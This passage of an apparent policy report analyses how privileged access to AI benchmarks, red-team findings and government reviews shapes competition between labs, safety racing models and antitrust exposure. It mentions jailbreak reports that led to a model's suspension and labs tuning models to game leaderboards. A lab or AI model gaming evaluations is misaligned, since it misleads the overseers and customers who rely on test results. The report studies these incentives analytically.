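The index calculation has other limits. It uses an average rate, but the best score rises in jumps when labs release new models. A lab loses little if no competitor launches during its delay and a lot if one launches the day before the delay ends. A delay also does not make the model less capable, and its developer can keep training the next one. The index measures test performance rather than sales, so it does not show how many customers would switch during a month's wait.

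The financial cost of a suspension probably depends on its timing. Bove reports that investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026 and that the company was preparing to go public, in a tight race with OpenAI. A suspension just before a share sale could worry investors far more than one would expect from the 0.7 index points, because it would remind them that the government could switch off the company's main product.

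### What drug and device reviews suggest

Faster drug reviews have a market price because drug companies buy and sell them. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) awards a priority review voucher to a company that wins approval for a treatment for certain neglected tropical diseases or rare childhood diseases. The company can sell the voucher or use it to speed up the review of another drug. The FDA aims to complete a priority review in six months instead of the standard ten, so a voucher saves about four months.

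AbbVie paid a record $350 million for a voucher in 2015. Prices later stayed around $100 million for several years, then rose to roughly $150 million in 2025. At those later prices, buyers paid about $25 million to $38 million for each month saved.

A voucher can also change which company gets approval first. In 2014 Sanofi and Regeneron bought one for $67.5 million and used it for Praluent, a cholesterol drug. They applied for approval about three months after Amgen applied for its competing drug, Repatha, but got it in July 2015, about a month before Amgen. Repatha still went on to sell more than Praluent.

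These prices do not carry over directly to AI models. A new drug can have a decade or more of protected sales, so four months is a few per cent of that period, whereas one month is more than a third of the time between Fable 5 and its successor. On the other hand, a drug company can gain extra months of sales before its patents expire by launching early, while an AI lab may lose its lead as soon as a competitor launches. Voucher prices also depend on how many are for sale. AI labs cannot buy an equivalent, although the staff and computing power that Anthropic offered the government might speed up its reviews.

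In *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017), the economist Ariel Stern compared FDA approval times for high-risk medical devices and found that the first device of a kind took 34% longer, or 7.2 months, than those that followed. Stern estimated that a delay of this length costs at least 7% of the total expense of bringing such a device to market. Small firms were also less likely to be first in a new category, which is consistent with the delay being harder for them to afford.

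The summer of 2026 loosely fits this pattern. Anthropic was first and lost 19 days, while OpenAI was second and lost 13. But two cases are too few to establish it, especially when one began with a jailbreak report and the other with a request before launch. Later devices also do much the same job as the first, so reviewers can reuse what they have learned, but each leading AI model may have abilities that no reviewer has seen before. The leading labs could then face the long first review repeatedly.

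Stern also found that technical novelty explained little of the difference in approval times. Reviews of a type of device became much shorter once the FDA published objective guidelines for it. If AI reviews work the same way, publishing the US framework's procedures could shorten the wait even for labs that already know them, because officials would have a settled standard to apply.

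## Effects on competition between labs and on safety

Higher scores and earlier releases help a lab only if someone outside it responds to them. Customers move to better models, but published scores explain only part of their choices. Competitors also respond, and a lab that knows how close its rivals are may take more or fewer precautions.

### Whether higher scores bring customers

The best evidence comes from businesses and programmers who pay for models by the token, a short piece of text. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025), which has two Microsoft employees among its authors, compared benchmark scores with usage on OpenRouter and on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Leading models usually kept first place for only a few months. The ten most-used models in late 2025 had held 20% of the market four months earlier. Customers moved to stronger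 models as prices fell. The blogger asator, in *LLMs werden radikal billiger*, quotes a later version of the study, in which the median benchmark score of the models in use rose from 0.30 to 0.44 during 2025.

A high score does not guarantee customers. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) tracked three model releases on OpenRouter in early 2025. Usage of each new model jumped, then levelled off within a few weeks. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 72.9% on a programming benchmark and cost $1.25 per million tokens. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 60.4% without its reasoning mode and cost $3, yet programmers and other customers used it more. The comparison is not entirely fair because OpenRouter at first offered only a free version of Gemini with strict usage limits. Claude 3.7's users came mainly from the previous Claude model, with no obvious loss for other labs.

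Price and the type of work also affect which models people use. Demirer and colleagues found that open models cost about 90% less than closed models with similar scores but accounted for less than 30% of tokens. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, concludes that many users will pay extra for quality or stability. Use of cheap models has since grown. Park (2026), in *Chinese AI Models Now Capture Up to 46% of US Enterprise Token Usage*, cites a CNBC investigation that found Chinese models had at least 30% of OpenRouter's tokens every week from February 2026. Programmers tend to choose models near the top of the benchmarks, while people who want translation or role-play often use much weaker ones. A few extra benchmark points are therefore probably worth most to labs that sell to programmers.

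None of these studies isolates the effect of a published score. A better model is likely to score higher and to win customers who never look at the score. Fradkin warns that other events around a release, such as a large app joining OpenRouter, could explain a change in usage. A cleaner test would compare the sales of equally good models whose scores differ only by luck, as with Cohere's two identical Arena entries.

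Interviews suggest that customers may use rankings mainly to draw up a shortlist. For *The Trust Paradox*, Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026) interviewed eight computer scientists, nearly all of whom distrusted leaderboards but still used them as a rough guide. The interviewees relied more on colleagues' advice than on leaderboards when choosing a model. Eight researchers are too few to show how companies buy AI, but companies may well use rankings in a similar way.

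There is less evidence about investment and government purchasing. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) notes that investors and the media rely on public evaluation results to decide which models are most useful, but it does not show how much money a higher score attracts. Demirer and colleagues cite an estimate by the investment firm Menlo Ventures that businesses' spending on access to models through APIs had reached $8.4 billion by mid-2025. If a higher score shifted even one per cent of that spending, the $84 million would pay for a great deal of private testing. Customers who pick the top model may gain little, since *SOTA or Luck?* found several statistically indistinguishable leaders on 12 of 14 benchmarks.

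### A race between two labs

Labs also learn from scores how they compare with each other. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how this knowledge affects the precautions labs take. The paper is about a race to build the first very powerful AI, but its model applies to any technology race in which finishing first brings a large advantage.

Each lab has a capability c, which is equally likely to be anything between 0 and μ. It chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). Precautions slow it down, so

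race score = c − s

The lab with the highest race score wins. The higher μ is, the more the outcome depends on capability and the less a lab can improve its chances by cutting precautions. The winner's project succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A lab whose competitor succeeds gets 1 − e, where e is the "enmity" between them. If e is 1, a lab considers a competitor's success as bad as a disaster.

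Suppose there are two labs, with e = 1 and μ = 2. If neither knows any capability, including its own, both choose the same safety level s. A lab that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, which adds εse/μ to its expected payoff. But it would have won half the time anyway, and the added risk in those cases lowers its expected payoff by ε/2. The gain and the loss are equal when s = μ/(2e), which is 1 here, so both labs take full precautions.

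If each lab knows only its own capability, it chooses s = c/(1 + e), or half its capability in this example. A weak lab takes fewer precautions because it would otherwise probably lose.

If both capabilities are public and the stronger lab leads by Δ, the weaker lab can win only by choosing a safety level below s − Δ, where s is the leader's level. Winning in this way is worth at most s − Δ to the weaker lab, while losing is worth (1 − e)s. The leader therefore chooses the highest safety level at which overtaking does not pay:

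s = Δ / e, up to a maximum of 1

The table applies these rules to two labs with capabilities of 1.2 and 0.9. The last column averages the risk over all possible pairs of capabilities.

| What the labs know | Stronger lab's safety level | Chance of disaster | Average chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.0 | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own capability | 0.6 | 40% | 33% |
| Both capabilities | 0.3 | 70% | 42% |

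Public knowledge is dangerous in this example because the labs are close in capability. If the weaker lab's capability were only 0.1, a leader that knew this could take full precautions and still win, while a leader that knew only its own capability would keep its safety at 0.6.

As μ rises, both kinds of race become safer, but the risk falls faster when capabilities are private. A reckless winner is then likely only if both labs are weak, whereas with public capabilities the labs only need to be close in capability, which happens more often. At μ = 10, the average risk is about 1% when capabilities are private and 10% when they are public.

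Making capabilities public can also lower the risk. With e = 0.5 and μ = 1, the average risk is 56% if each lab knows only its own capability and 42% if both capabilities are public. In the model, risk is always lowest when neither lab knows any capability, including its own, but this result is a poor guide for AI testing because the model assumes that labs know how to be safe without knowing how capable they are. In practice, a hacking test shows both how capable an AI system is and how dangerous it could be, so a lab that skipped the test would not know which precautions it needed.

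### When knowledge makes a race safer

Armstrong and colleagues assume that even the smallest lead guarantees victory. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allow for luck:

chance of winning = 1 / (1 + exp(−m × lead))

The lead is the difference in race scores, and m measures how decisive a lead is. A lead of 0.3 gives a 57% chance of winning when m is 1, 86% when m is 6, and almost 100% when m is 20.

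If luck matters a lot, cutting precautions does little to help a lab win, so even closely matched labs remain careful. Public knowledge then helps because labs that are far apart can see the gap and compete less. In the paper's main illustration, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge until m reaches about 6, and more dangerous above that.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate both effects with the Cold War. The public launch of the Soviet satellite Sputnik in 1957 led the United States, which was close behind, to speed up its own programme. In the same period, Soviet leaders exaggerated their stock of long-range missiles. The United States thought it was far behind and built missiles rapidly, but by 1961 it had learned that the Soviet Union had only four. These cases don't test the model, because the researchers could choose examples that fit it.

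In one analysis of races where the loser's precautions also affect the risk of disaster, both sides are less careful because each gets only part of the benefit of its own precautions. AI labs are in a similar position, since several release powerful models and any of these could cause harm.

Information can also help labs coordinate a slowdown. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that are developing a dangerous technology and can each stop permanently at any time. When the danger is high enough, each prefers to stop if the other does too. If they see each other's decisions immediately, neither goes beyond a certain point. If the news arrives too slowly, both may keep going until a disaster happens. Faster news does not always help, because when trust is moderate, it can tempt each company to wait for the other to stop first.

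*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents a second model, in which companies can pause and resume development. The companies find it harder to hold back if each can hide its newest technology until release, because one that stops holding back can build a large lead before its competitor notices.

The two approaches reach different conclusions partly because labs learn different things in each. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, labs learn how many precautions they must give up to win, and they choose only once. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, labs learn whether a competitor is slowing down, and they can respond. Benchmark scores mostly provide the first kind of information. Outside testers who see unreleased models could provide the second, if labs allowed them to report whether development had slowed.

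Researchers also disagree about whether greater danger discourages racing. In Fudenberg and Koh's second model, all-out racing cannot occur when the risk is high. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a large prize for finishing first makes competitors race no matter how bad the disaster would be. AI labs probably face a smaller prize at present, since the most-used model changes every few months.

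### When only one lab has the information

Armstrong and colleagues assume that all labs have the same information, but their example can also show what happens when one lab has more. Suppose again that e = 1 and μ = 2, and each lab expects the other to know only its own capability. Both plan to set safety at half their capability. Then one secretly learns the other's capability.

If the stronger lab, at 1.2, learns that its competitor is at 0.9, it can work out that the competitor's race score will be 0.45. It can then raise its own safety from 0.6 to almost 0.75 and still win, which lowers the chance of disaster from 40% to about 25%. If instead the weaker lab learns that the stronger lab is at 1.2, it can work out that the stronger lab's race score will be 0.6. It can then win by cutting its own safety from 0.45 to just under 0.3, which raises the chance of disaster from 40% to about 70%.

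Averaged over all possible pairs of capabilities, the chance of disaster is 33% if neither lab has the extra information, 17% if the stronger lab has it, and 50% if the weaker lab has it. If access to the information were unrelated to strength, the average risk would stay at 33%, but the informed lab would win 75% of races instead of 50%. A large competitive advantage can therefore leave the average risk unchanged. This calculation assumes that the other lab doesn't suspect its rival has the information, because it would change its own plans if it did.

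Privileged access to tests goes mostly to leading labs, which is the safer arrangement in this example. But competitors' inflated scores can make a race more dangerous, even if they mislead no customers, because the leader may underestimate its lead. When both capabilities are public and e is 1, the leader's safety level equals its lead. If a competitor's tuned score makes a lead of 0.9 look like 0.6, the leader reduces its safety level to 0.6, and the chance of disaster rises from 10% to 40%.

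A lab that does not know its position in the race may also react to its competitors' behaviour. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people play a race for money. In each round, a "safe" choice moved a player forward one step. An "unsafe" choice moved the player 1.5 steps and paid more, but increased the risk of a setback if the player won or tied. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

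The planned tests found no difference between the 60% and 90% groups, and players' general attitudes to risk did not predict their choices. An exploratory analysis of 338 participants then found that, for players who were level with their opponent and had just chosen safely, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just made one. Players who were behind also seemed to take more risks, but this was statistically significant in only one of the two main versions of the analysis. If labs behave like these players, news that a competitor has skipped its safety tests could encourage others to do the same.

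### When one lab has better safety tests

A lab with better safety tests can find and fix problems faster, so precautions slow it down less. Suppose that e is 0.5, both capabilities are public, and the stronger lab leads by 0.3. Now suppose that better tests halve the amount by which a given level of safety reduces a lab's race score. The same reasoning as before gives these results:

| Who has the better tests | Leader's safety level | Chance of disaster |
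|---|---|---|
| Neither lab | 0.6 | 40% |
| Only the leader | 1.0 | 0% |
| Only the follower | 0.4 | 60% |
| Both labs | 1.0 | 0% |

Giving better tests only to the follower makes the race more dangerous, because the follower can then overtake the leader without taking as much risk as before, and the leader responds by cutting precautions. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a study of competition between states, similarly warns that competitors may respond to safer technology by taking more risks.

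In this example, the leader can share its tests without making the race more dangerous, but it might still keep them to itself to protect its lead. *The IAEA Solution* describes a possible bargain in which a leader shares some discoveries and a competitor agrees not to pursue a particular dangerous technology. Whether the bargain holds depends partly on how far ahead the leader is. AI labs could include safety tests in a similar bargain, but the study is about competing states.

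### Whether privileged testing rewards careful labs

Supporters of privileged testing can argue that it rewards labs for being careful. A lab that opens its models to outside testers gets expert findings, stronger safeguards and perhaps more customers, which gives its competitors a reason to do the same. The number of labs with CAISI agreements did rise from two in 2024 to five in May 2026, but the newer participants may have joined because of government pressure or concern about AI hacking.

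There is even less evidence that customers pay for safety. *State of AI* suggests that users will pay more for a model they trust more, but its usage data cannot separate trust from quality. A bank might pay more for a well-tested model because a failure would be expensive, while a hobbyist might see the safeguards as a nuisance.

Unequal access could also reduce risk by keeping some competitors out. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) presents a model in which dividing the industry's resources among more companies leads them to spend more on speed and less on safety. But a lab denied good tests may still build models, with less idea of what could go wrong.

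Some labs may prefer to let a competitor go first. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) shows that competition can lead companies to release AI too early, but can also lead them to wait and learn from a competitor's experience. A lab might likewise let another go through a new government review first, then copy whatever satisfied the officials. The first lab would do most of the work of finding out what the rules mean in practice.

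### Safety findings as trade secrets

Labs publish relatively little about the dangers they find. In the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, companies scored 32% for disclosing risks and were more open about capabilities. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reviewed 12 companies and found that only three had committed to publishing risk assessments regularly. It gave Amazon 75% for its plans to share information about threats with governments and other developers, but most of the companies scored 25% or less.

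These figures do not show that competition causes the secrecy, because labs may also withhold details that could help attackers or give someone grounds to sue. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) reports that participants at an expert workshop thought companies may have strong reasons to suppress risk information unless the law protects those that disclose it. Some participants favoured giving each audience a different level of detail, depending on its security clearance or legal role.

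*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) explains how competition could add to the secrecy. A lab that publicly warns of a dangerous ability also hints that its research is advanced. One example is Anthropic's April 2026 announcement that Claude Mythos Preview had found serious software vulnerabilities. OpenAI's chief executive called it "fear-based marketing", but no public evidence shows that the announcement changed OpenAI's plans.

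In Ding's model, a lab that finds a danger can warn the public, which lets others strengthen their defences. But the warning may also lead a competitor to speed up its own research. The most advanced labs have the most to lose from this, so they stay silent more often. In one numerical example, advanced labs publish 18% of their dangerous findings and other labs publish 28%. The competitor speeds up after 61% of the warnings.

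Ding then adds a confidential way to warn defenders. With this channel, labs in the model report 31% to 33% of their findings, and the competitor speeds up after only 8% of public warnings. Accident risk falls by more than six times as much as it did without the channel. Ding chose the numbers to illustrate the model, so they are not estimates of what real labs would do.

Keeping a finding from competitors can therefore improve safety if the people who need to act on it still receive it. CAISI and UK AISI can receive findings in confidence. The Frontier Model Forum is less like Ding's confidential channel because its members compete with one another. A lab that reports a new danger to the Forum may reveal its progress to its main competitors.

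Paying labs to issue public warnings could increase the risk of accidents. In Ding's model, if a lab gains nothing from a warning except a safer world, its warnings always reduce accident risk, because it stays silent when it expects the competitor's response to do more harm than good. A large enough payment can persuade the lab to publish anyway, and favourable publicity could have the same effect.

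### What testing can cost labs and testers

A lab can also use privileged access to prepare for a test instead of making its model better or safer. Singh and colleagues warn that an unrepresentative leaderboard can draw research towards less useful problems. Evidence of such preparation is fairly good for ordinary rankings, since Meta tuned a version of Llama 4 to please Arena's voters. For safety tests the concern is mostly theoretical, since no public evidence shows that a leading lab has blocked only the exact attacks in a red-team report.

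Labs may also lose business by cooperating with reviewers. Anthropic and OpenAI had both worked closely with government testers before the release delays of summer 2026. However, Anthropic's suspension followed a jailbreak report, so it was not simply a penalty for taking part in tests.

The race model shows how such delays could affect safety. When both capabilities are public and e is 1, a leader with a lead of 0.3 chooses a safety level of 0.3. If a review shortens that lead by a third, the leader's safety level falls to 0.2. The review still reduces the overall risk if fixing the problems it finds lowers risk by more than the drop in safety level raises it.

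Finally, testers may be reluctant to upset the few labs they depend on. Arena depends on labs for income, and METR depends on them for access to models. Google's decision to leave Scale AI shows how quickly a large client can leave, though Google was concerned about Scale's ownership, not an unfavourable test result. The worry is reasonable, but the evidence for it is indirect, since none of these cases shows a tester softening its findings to keep a client.

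The number of potential clients has also grown less than the number of AI developers. Demirer and colleagues counted 43 model developers on OpenRouter at the start of 2025 and 85 by December, but most of the newcomers specialised in open models. The number of developers with closed models stayed fairly stable, and outsiders can test those models before release only with the lab's permission.

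## How antitrust law treats access to shared tests

A lab that cannot get access to an important test could ask a court to make the owner share it. The lab would probably lose, because competition law generally lets a company choose whom it deals with. Courts have been much less tolerant when competitors run a test or a membership body together and use it against a rival.

The main US statute, the Sherman Act of 1890, treats these situations separately. Section 1 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Section 2 prohibits a company from gaining or keeping a monopoly by improper means, but not from simply having one. Courts condemn a few kinds of agreement, such as price-fixing, without examining their effects, and judge most others under the "rule of reason". Under that rule, the plaintiff must show that the agreement harms competition in a defined market. The defendant can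 then offer a legitimate business reason, and the plaintiff can answer that a less harmful arrangement would have achieved the same goal. A plaintiff who wins can recover three times its losses.

### Essential facilities

An essential facility is a resource that rivals need to compete and cannot duplicate. The idea goes back to *United States v. Terminal Railroad Association* (1912). A group of railway companies had bought the bridges, ferry and terminals at St Louis, so other railways could not cross the Mississippi there without using the group's facilities. The Supreme Court let the group keep the combined system but required it to admit other railways as co-owners on fair terms. The group also had to carry the traffic of railways that did not join, on terms as nearly equal as possible.

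In *MCI v. AT&T* (1983), a federal appeals court applied the idea to a single company. MCI sold long-distance calls but needed AT&T's local networks to reach its customers' telephones. MCI had to prove that a monopolist controlled the facility, that a competitor could not reasonably duplicate it, that the monopolist denied the competitor its use, and that the monopolist could feasibly have provided it. The court upheld the finding that AT&T had unlawfully refused to connect MCI.

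The Supreme Court cast doubt on such claims in *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), where a customer complained that Verizon gave rival telephone companies poor access to its network. The Court said it had never recognised the essential-facilities doctrine, and declined either to adopt or to reject it. It worried that forced sharing would discourage companies from building valuable things and require judges to set prices and terms. Sharing also makes competitors negotiate with each other, and they might use those negotiations to collude.

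A company that ends an existing arrangement with a competitor is in a weaker legal position than one that never had an arrangement. In *Aspen Skiing* (1985), the owner of three of the four ski mountains at Aspen stopped offering a joint pass with the fourth and would not sell its competitor lift tickets even at full price. The Supreme Court upheld the verdict against the owner, although it later said in *Trinko* that the case was at or near the limit of liability under section 2. A lab that had lost access to a test would therefore have a somewhat better claim than one that never had it.

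### Seals of approval and standards bodies

*Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961) concerned the American Gas Association's seal of approval, which it gave to gas appliances that passed its safety tests. Radiant Burners submitted its heater twice, and the heater failed both times. The company alleged that the tests were not objective, that makers of competing heaters influenced them, and that the association's member utilities refused to supply gas to heaters without the seal. The Supreme Court ruled that these allegations, if true, described an illegal boycott.

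A standards body can also be liable for what its volunteers do. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers publishes a safety code for boilers. An executive of the leading maker of boiler cut-off devices sat on one of its committees and helped draft a question about devices like those made by a newcomer, Hydrolevel. The committee's chairman replied with a letter implying that such devices were unsafe, and the leading company's salesmen showed it to customers. In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), the Supreme Court held the society liable, even though it had gained nothing.

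In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), steel companies had recruited 230 people to join the National Fire Protection Association and vote against allowing plastic pipes for electrical wiring. The proposal lost by four votes. Many state and local governments adopt the association's code as law, so the companies argued that they had only been lobbying, which antitrust law permits. The Supreme Court disagreed because the association was a private body whose voters had a financial interest in the outcome.

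These cases would apply directly to the body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up to certify AI auditors. A certificate alone would probably be lawful, since Radiant Burners was harmed mainly by utilities' refusal to supply gas for its heaters. The closest AI equivalent would be an agreement among cloud companies, some of which own competing labs, to host only models that a certified auditor had passed. Courts now usually judge standards under the rule of reason, so an excluded lab would have to show harm to competition as well as unfair treatment.

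### Closed membership

The Associated Press, a news agency owned by its member newspapers, made it hard for newspapers that competed with existing members to join and forbade members to sell news to outsiders. Excluded papers could buy from other agencies, but in *Associated Press v. United States* (1945) the Supreme Court rejected that as a defence. The agency did not have to admit everyone, but it could no longer treat applicants differently because they competed with its members.

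The Court was more lenient forty years later in *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985). A buying cooperative of about 100 office-supply shops had expelled a member without an explanation or a hearing. The Court held that such an expulsion is automatically illegal only if the cooperative has market power or exclusive access to something businesses need to compete effectively.

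The Frontier Model Forum, whose six members exchange jailbreaks and other findings, would probably benefit from this rule. A lab it turned away would struggle to show that the findings are essential, because FAR.AI reported that every weakness it found in July 2026 belonged to a class with known defences. The Forum also has an obvious reason to require a record of safety. The lab's case would be stronger if a member could veto a direct competitor, or if the Forum rejected a lab that met all its published conditions, but there is no public evidence of either.

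### The European rules

EU law prohibits a dominant company from abusing its position, but *Bronner* (1998) makes it hard to prove that refusing access is an abuse. The publisher of a small Austrian newspaper wanted a much larger rival, Mediaprint, to include it in the country's only nationwide home-delivery service. The Court of Justice held that a refusal is abusive only if it is likely to eliminate all competition from the company requesting access, has no objective justification, and concerns a service with no actual or potential substitute. The publisher had to show that a second delivery service would be unprofitable even for a paper with Mediaprint's circulation, not just for a paper as small as its own.

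The Court relaxed this test in February 2025 in *Alphabet v AGCM*. Google's Android Auto displays phone apps on a car's dashboard. The Italian company Enel X asked Google to make it work with an app for finding and booking charging points. Google declined, and the Italian competition authority fined it €102 million. The Court held that access need not be indispensable if a dominant company built its platform for other companies to use as well. A refusal can then be abusive even if access would only make the app more attractive to customers. The dominant company may refuse if access would endanger the platform or is technically impossible. Otherwise it must develop what the app needs to work with the platform within a reasonable time, and may charge an appropriate fee.

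A leaderboard is more like Android Auto than a newspaper delivery network, because its owner built it to test other companies' models. An excluded lab therefore has a better chance under EU law than under US law, provided that the leaderboard's owner is dominant.

### Three possible claims

The table shows how these elements would apply to private tests on Arena, OpenAI's exclusive access to part of FrontierMath, and a place in a US government testing programme.

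| Element | Private tests on Arena | Part of FrontierMath | Government testing place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market power | Possible in rankings by user vote, doubtful in AI testing generally | Weak | Strong, but governmental |
| Necessity | Useful but not essential | Low | High if customers or officials come to expect a review |
| Ability to duplicate | Partial, since few others have as many voters | Easy for a leading lab | None for classified tests |
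| Refusal | Hard to show, since any lab may apply | Clear for the questions, but not for scoring | Possible, since officials choose |
| Justification | Limited traffic | Secrecy and the cost of the problems | Security and limited staff |
| Where the claim probably fails | Refusal, and Arena does not compete with labs | Ability to duplicate | Antitrust law does not cover the federal government |

### Private tests on a leaderboard

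A lab that sued Arena would first have to define the market. Arena might dominate public rankings based on human votes, but Artificial Analysis, Scale AI and Epoch AI also test models. A judge who thought labs could use those evaluators instead would probably find that Arena has no monopoly.

The lab would also face the problem that Arena does not make AI models, so it does not compete with the lab. *Intergraph v. Intel* (1999) concerned a similar kind of privileged access. Intel had given Intergraph, a workstation maker, confidential technical information and early chip samples, but withdrew them after Intergraph accused it of infringing patents. A federal appeals court rejected Intergraph's antitrust claims, partly because the two companies did not compete in the market that Intel had allegedly monopolised.

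A refusal by Arena is hard to prove because its published policy lets any provider test several variants if there is capacity. Singh and colleagues found that some labs tested far fewer private models than others, but did not show that Arena turned any of them away. A lab whose application Arena had rejected would have better evidence. Arena could argue that it had too few votes, though this defence would be more convincing if it explained in its rules how it divides them.

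EU law also prohibits a dominant company from treating comparable customers differently if this puts some at a competitive disadvantage. The Court of Justice considered this rule in *MEO* (2018), where a Portuguese television company had to pay higher royalties than its competitor to a performers' rights organisation. The organisation, like Arena, did not compete with its customers. The Court ruled that a disadvantage alone does not break the rule and that authorities must examine whether the difference in treatment can distort competition. A temporary gain of about ten rating points from private testing might not meet that standard.

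False-advertising law may suit some complaints better than antitrust law. Suppose a lab advertises a rank that a different version of its model earned. Under the US Lanham Act, a competitor could sue over the misleading claim without proving that anyone has a monopoly. The competitor would still have to show that it lost business because of the claim, which is difficult when many other things affect which model customers choose.

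### A benchmark that one lab owns

OpenAI competes with the labs that cannot see its FrontierMath problems, so it could not rely on *Intergraph* as a defense. But a section 2 claim requires a monopoly, or a dangerous probability of gaining one, and the lead among AI models changes every few months. Owning one benchmark would not give OpenAI power over the sale of models.

The clearest reason the claim would fail is that any leading lab could afford to commission its own problems. A rival would struggle to argue that it needs FrontierMath in particular because of the attention the test gets, since Epoch AI can already give the rival a score and Anthropic reached first place without being able to study the private problems. OpenAI could also defend the secrecy as protection against contamination, though that does not explain why only OpenAI should have the solutions.

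A rival could instead challenge the contract between OpenAI and Epoch AI under section 1. In *Tampa Electric v. Nashville Coal* (1961), the Supreme Court held that an exclusive contract is unlawful only if it closes off a substantial share of the relevant market to competitors. A contract for one mathematics benchmark among many would fall far short of that threshold. The challenge would be stronger if a few labs signed exclusive contracts with most of the organisations able to write hard tests.

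In Europe, OpenAI would argue that the strict *Bronner* test applies because it never meant other labs to read the private problems. A rival would point out that Epoch AI uses those problems to test everyone's models. Even under the Android Auto rule, which is more generous to rivals, the rival would have to prove that OpenAI is dominant.

The US Clayton Act also prohibits acquisitions, including partial stakes, that may substantially lessen competition, so it could apply to Meta's purchase of 49% of Scale AI. Anyone challenging the purchase would have to show that the stake lets Meta weaken the testing its rivals rely on or learn their secrets. There is no public evidence of either.

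### Why government decisions mostly fall outside antitrust law

The Sherman Act applies to "persons", and in *United States Postal Service v. Flamingo Industries* (2004) the Supreme Court held that the Postal Service is not a person under the Act because it is part of the federal government. The same reasoning would protect CAISI and the National Security Agency. EU competition law covers economic activity, so it does not apply when a public authority exercises its official powers.

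Antitrust law also lets companies ask the government for favourable rules. Under *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), competitors may lobby together even if they hope to harm a rival. The labs that commented on the secret US testing framework therefore have a strong defence against any claim over those comments. But if two labs privately agreed to keep a certain customer off their lists of trusted partners, officials' approval of the lists would not necessarily protect them.

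An excluded lab could sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets a court overturn an agency's final decision if it is arbitrary or exceeds the agency's legal authority. But a court might not regard exclusion from a voluntary programme as a final decision with legal consequences. The executive order behind the framework disclaims any right enforceable in court, and judges usually defer to officials on national security. The Act does not cover the president's decisions, and Congress has exempted most export-control decisions from it, including the kind that took Claude Fable 5 off the market.

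Constitutional claims remain possible. In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), the president had ordered a Chinese-owned company, on security grounds, to sell wind-farm projects it had bought near a US Navy site. A federal appeals court ruled that the company should have received the unclassified evidence and a chance to answer it. That protection depended on the company already owning the projects. A lab whose product the government has suspended could make a similar argument, but one that only wants a place in testing probably could not. A lab could also sue if officials had excluded it for criticising the government, but it would need evidence of their motive. The usual way to look for such evidence is the Freedom of Information Act, which can be slow, as Protect Democracy's suit for the framework shows.

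British courts can review whether a public body acted lawfully, fairly and rationally, which would cover a refusal by UK AISI. But they would be reluctant to tell the institute how to use its few experts. In the EU, a developer can go to the EU courts to challenge a European Commission decision about its model.

### When sharing tests could become collusion

Antitrust law could also make labs share too little. Labs that exchange test results learn about each other's unreleased models, which could help them agree to compete less.

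A textbook model of cartels shows why. Suppose n companies split a market's profits equally. One that cheats takes all the profits until the others notice, after which competition wipes out everyone's profits. If companies discount future profits at a rate of r a year, the agreement can last only if they detect cheating within

longest detection time = (1/r) × ln(n / (n − 1))

For four companies and a discount rate of 100% (r = 1), this is about three and a half months. For six companies, it is about two months. That rate is very high, but profits several years away may count for little in a market where the best model changes so often. A lab that secretly broke an agreement to slow down might not be found out until its next release, while shared tests of unfinished models could reveal it within weeks. Fudenberg and Koh's work on races suggests this visibility could also help labs slow down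 for good reasons.

Courts distinguish between kinds of information that competitors share. In *American Column & Lumber v. United States* (1921), hardwood producers sent each other detailed reports on sales, stocks and future production, along with advice not to produce too much. The Supreme Court found this illegal. In *Maple Flooring v. United States* (1925), it allowed a trade association to circulate average costs and figures on past sales without naming customers. By analogy, labs run little risk when they share a jailbreak or a grader for testing chemical-weapons safeguards, more when they share the scores of unreleased models, and the most when they share release dates or training plans.

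An outside organisation that handles the data can also be sued. Law360's *Frozen Potato Benchmarker Can't Appeal Dismissal Loss* reports that a company that provides benchmarking to the frozen-potato market must keep defending against price-fixing claims after failing to have them dismissed. "Benchmarking" there means comparing companies' business data, not testing AI models, but a third-party evaluator that passed one lab's confidential results to another could face a similar accusation.

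Competitors can break the law by agreeing on the pace of technical progress even if they never discuss prices. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the largest American carmakers of conspiring to delay anti-pollution devices, and they settled without admitting it. In 2021 the European Commission found that BMW, Daimler and Volkswagen had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. It fined BMW and Volkswagen a total of €875 million and spared Daimler, which had revealed the agreement.

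### The labs' request for an exemption

Labs have worried for some time that joint safety work could break antitrust law. Gold reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (September 2026) that senators had tried earlier that year to add a narrow exemption for AI companies to the annual defence bill, and had at one point secured it.

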